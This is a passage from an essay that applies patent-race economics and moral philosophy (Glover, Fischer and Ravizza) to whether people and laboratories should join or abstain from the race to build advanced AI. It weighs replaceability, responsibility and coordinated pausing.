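| Rivals gain all of it | 20% | 5 years |
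| Another laboratory also withdraws, and nobody replaces either | 12% | 8.3 years |

Economists have studied such reactions in models of patent races. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury gave each firm a chance of making an invention that stayed constant over time and depended on how much the firm spent. The first to succeed won the whole prize. When Loury's firms have fewer rivals, each spends more, though generally not enough to replace a firm that has left. A year later, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde had firms pay for research as they go instead of in a single sum at the start. With that change, each firm spends less when it has fewer rivals. AI companies pay in both ways, since they build data centres in advance and pay for staff and electricity every month. We therefore can't predict from economic theory alone whether the remaining laboratories would speed up.

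The staff matter too. An engineer who refuses a job at a laboratory can be fairly sure that someone else will take it. But if that person comes from another AI company, the field still has one engineer fewer than it would have had. Drago thinks the field is extraordinarily short of people who can advance the frontier, and cites reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, then raised the offer to $1.5 billion when he refused. If Drago is right, such people are hard to replace. But one star's pay offer is weak evidence about ordinary engineers, and a firm may pay partly to keep a star away from its rivals. Engineers will also become easier to replace as AI does more of the research.

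### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines the excuse through a scientist who is offered work on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country didn't do the research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could use the same excuse, since somebody will always take those jobs. He doesn't reject the excuse on that ground alone. As a consequentialist, he judges acts by their results, so he has to find out whether refusing would really make no difference.

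Glover distinguishes acts that make no difference from acts that make a very small one. In his example, 100 armed bandits steal the lunches of 100 villagers, one each. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate of 100 beans. Each bandit can claim to have done no noticeable harm to anyone, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, each contribution counts as its fraction of the total. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

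It doesn't apply where the result is all or nothing. An extra vote for a candidate who has already won doesn't change the result. AI's arrival in the five-laboratory model is similar, because one remaining laboratory is enough. The date of arrival is more like the beans. If a laboratory of 1,000 people brings AI forward by 15 months, each person's equal share is about 11 hours. If the person who would otherwise have been hired is 95 per cent as productive, taking the job brings AI forward by only about half an hour.

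*Making No Difference*, a set of Pomona College course notes (2021) on Glover, describes his warning about "size illusions", in which something looks trivial only because we compare it with a huge problem. An engineer's work might bring advanced AI forward by only half an hour, but if that AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, arriving that much earlier would save about 350 lives. The earlier arrival could also do harm if researchers needed the time to make the AI safe. The engineer's contribution isn't zero, and whether it is good or bad depends on which of these effects is larger.

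Glover's main reply to the weapons scientist concerns side effects. Refusing the job leaves him free to do something more useful, which the next candidate might not have chosen. It may also lower his colleagues' opinion of weapons research, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects can grow into what Glover calls a spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. AI laboratories sometimes follow each other's example, as when OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to outside evaluators. But nobody can predict when a spiral will start, and Glover admits that for an obscure scientist with a family to feed and no other prospects, the side effects may favour taking the job.

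He also considers a scientist who takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can without being sacked. Glover doubts that people can keep up a lie like that without becoming dishonest elsewhere, or losing the self-respect they need to act well. The same warning applies to anyone who joins an AI company to obstruct it secretly, but not to a researcher who openly joins its safety team.

### Answering for what you could not have prevented

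Glover asks what someone should do. A separate question is whether we can hold people responsible afterwards for an outcome they could not have prevented. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza discuss this in *Responsibility and Inevitability* (1991) and return to two of the same cases in *The Inevitable* (1992).

In "Assassin", Sam decides for his own reasons to kill the mayor. His friend Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that would make him do it if he wavered. Sam never wavers, so the device does nothing. He couldn't have prevented the mayor's death, but he is responsible for it, because the device played no part in it.

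In "Missile", Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan can't stop it, but she deflects it towards a less populated part of the city. Fischer and Ravizza hold Joan responsible for where it lands but not for the fact that Washington is bombed.

A laboratory that builds advanced AI first resembles Sam. Its rivals would have built it later, but the fact that someone else would have done a thing doesn't excuse the person who does it. A safety researcher who improves the design of a system that others are already building is more like Joan. The comparison with Sam isn't exact, because rival laboratories affect the winner by publishing ideas and putting it under pressure, so the winner may share the responsibility with them. Two laboratories might also succeed at the same moment. Eleonore Stump and Fischer discuss a case in which Betty starts an avalanche that destroys a camp, just as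 a goat kicks loose a boulder that would have been enough to destroy it on its own. They think Betty is still at least partly responsible.

Peter van Inwagen, another philosopher, disagrees about Sam. According to *Reply to van Inwagen*, he holds that people are responsible for a fact only if they were once able to prevent it. By that rule, a laboratory that could never have stopped AI's arrival isn't responsible for the fact that advanced AI exists. But it could have prevented narrower facts, such as that AI came from its data centre, in 2031, after a month of testing instead of a year. Both sides can therefore hold the laboratory responsible for how, when and by whom AI was built, while disagreeing about whether it is responsible for AI's existence.

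Failing to act may be different. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* retells another case from the 1991 article. John sees a child struggling in the sea and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, the child would have drowned before he could reach it. He may deserve blame for not trying, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for failing to save a child he couldn't have saved. Whiteley (1992), in *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility*, describes Fischer and Ravizza's account as asymmetrical because it allows people to be responsible for unavoidable actions but not for unavoidable omissions.

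If that is right, inevitability is a better excuse for failing to stop AI than for helping to build it. Someone who couldn't have stopped AI isn't responsible for failing to stop it, but it doesn't follow that they may as well help, because helping is an action.

### When joining makes sense

The best case for joining the race is that a safer builder displaces a less safe one. Suppose a sixth laboratory enters, also with a 4 per cent hazard. At today's level of knowledge, a system from any of the original five would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a system from the newcomer 5 per cent. The newcomer has a one-in-six chance of being first, so the overall risk falls from 20 to 17.5 per cent.

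But the combined hazard rises to 24 per cent, and the expected wait falls from 5 years to about 4 years and 2 months. If safety research is lowering every laboratory's risk by more than about 3 percentage points a year, losing those ten months adds more risk than the newcomer's care removes. If the newcomer instead takes its staff and chips from the other five, the combined hazard stays at 20 per cent, no time is lost, and the full benefit of the newcomer's care remains.

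The case for joining the race therefore holds only if the newcomer replaces its rivals' work rather than adding to it. The newcomer must also remain safer than its rivals under competitive pressure, and its entry must not make them race harder or, as OpenAI's did, lead to another rival. For an individual, joining a laboratory makes sense if they would act differently from the next candidate and have some influence over what the laboratory does.

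That influence has to last as long as the technology does. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* imagines a weapons designer who has good reason to build a weapon because she faces an aggressor. The design outlasts the emergency, and others can use it for purposes she would never have accepted. Leo Szilard, the physicist who did most to start work on the atomic bomb, feared that Germany would get one first. The United States used the bomb on Japan three months after Germany surrendered, despite a petition Szilard had organised against it.

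### When abstaining makes sense

The argument that abstaining has good consequences is strongest for people who are hard to replace, whose example others might follow, and who have something better to do. It also depends on somebody using the extra time to reduce the risk.

Some people would refuse even if none of this were true. Glover names their view after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie might come to rule the world, but not through him. An engineer who thinks this way doesn't need to know whether anyone would take the job instead. Glover objects that such people may avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer for it. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who can save nineteen captives by shooting one, when soldiers will otherwise shoot all twenty. A similar objection would apply to a careful researcher who refused a post,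 but only if the post would have let them prevent a disaster.

Fairness can also be a reason to hold back. Glover thinks that someone who stops helping to push a car wrongs the others, because they have to push harder, but that someone who doesn't vote for a party that will win anyway wrongs nobody. The Pomona notes reply that failing to do one's part can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. If the five laboratories agreed to pause and one secretly kept training, it would be exploiting the others' restraint, even if its progress hardly changed the date.

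A laboratory that thinks it is replaceable can offer to stop if the other four do, rather than either building or withdrawing alone. If they refuse, it has given up nothing. If all five stop and nobody else starts, the combined hazard falls to zero, and AI's arrival, which no single laboratory could prevent, is no longer certain.
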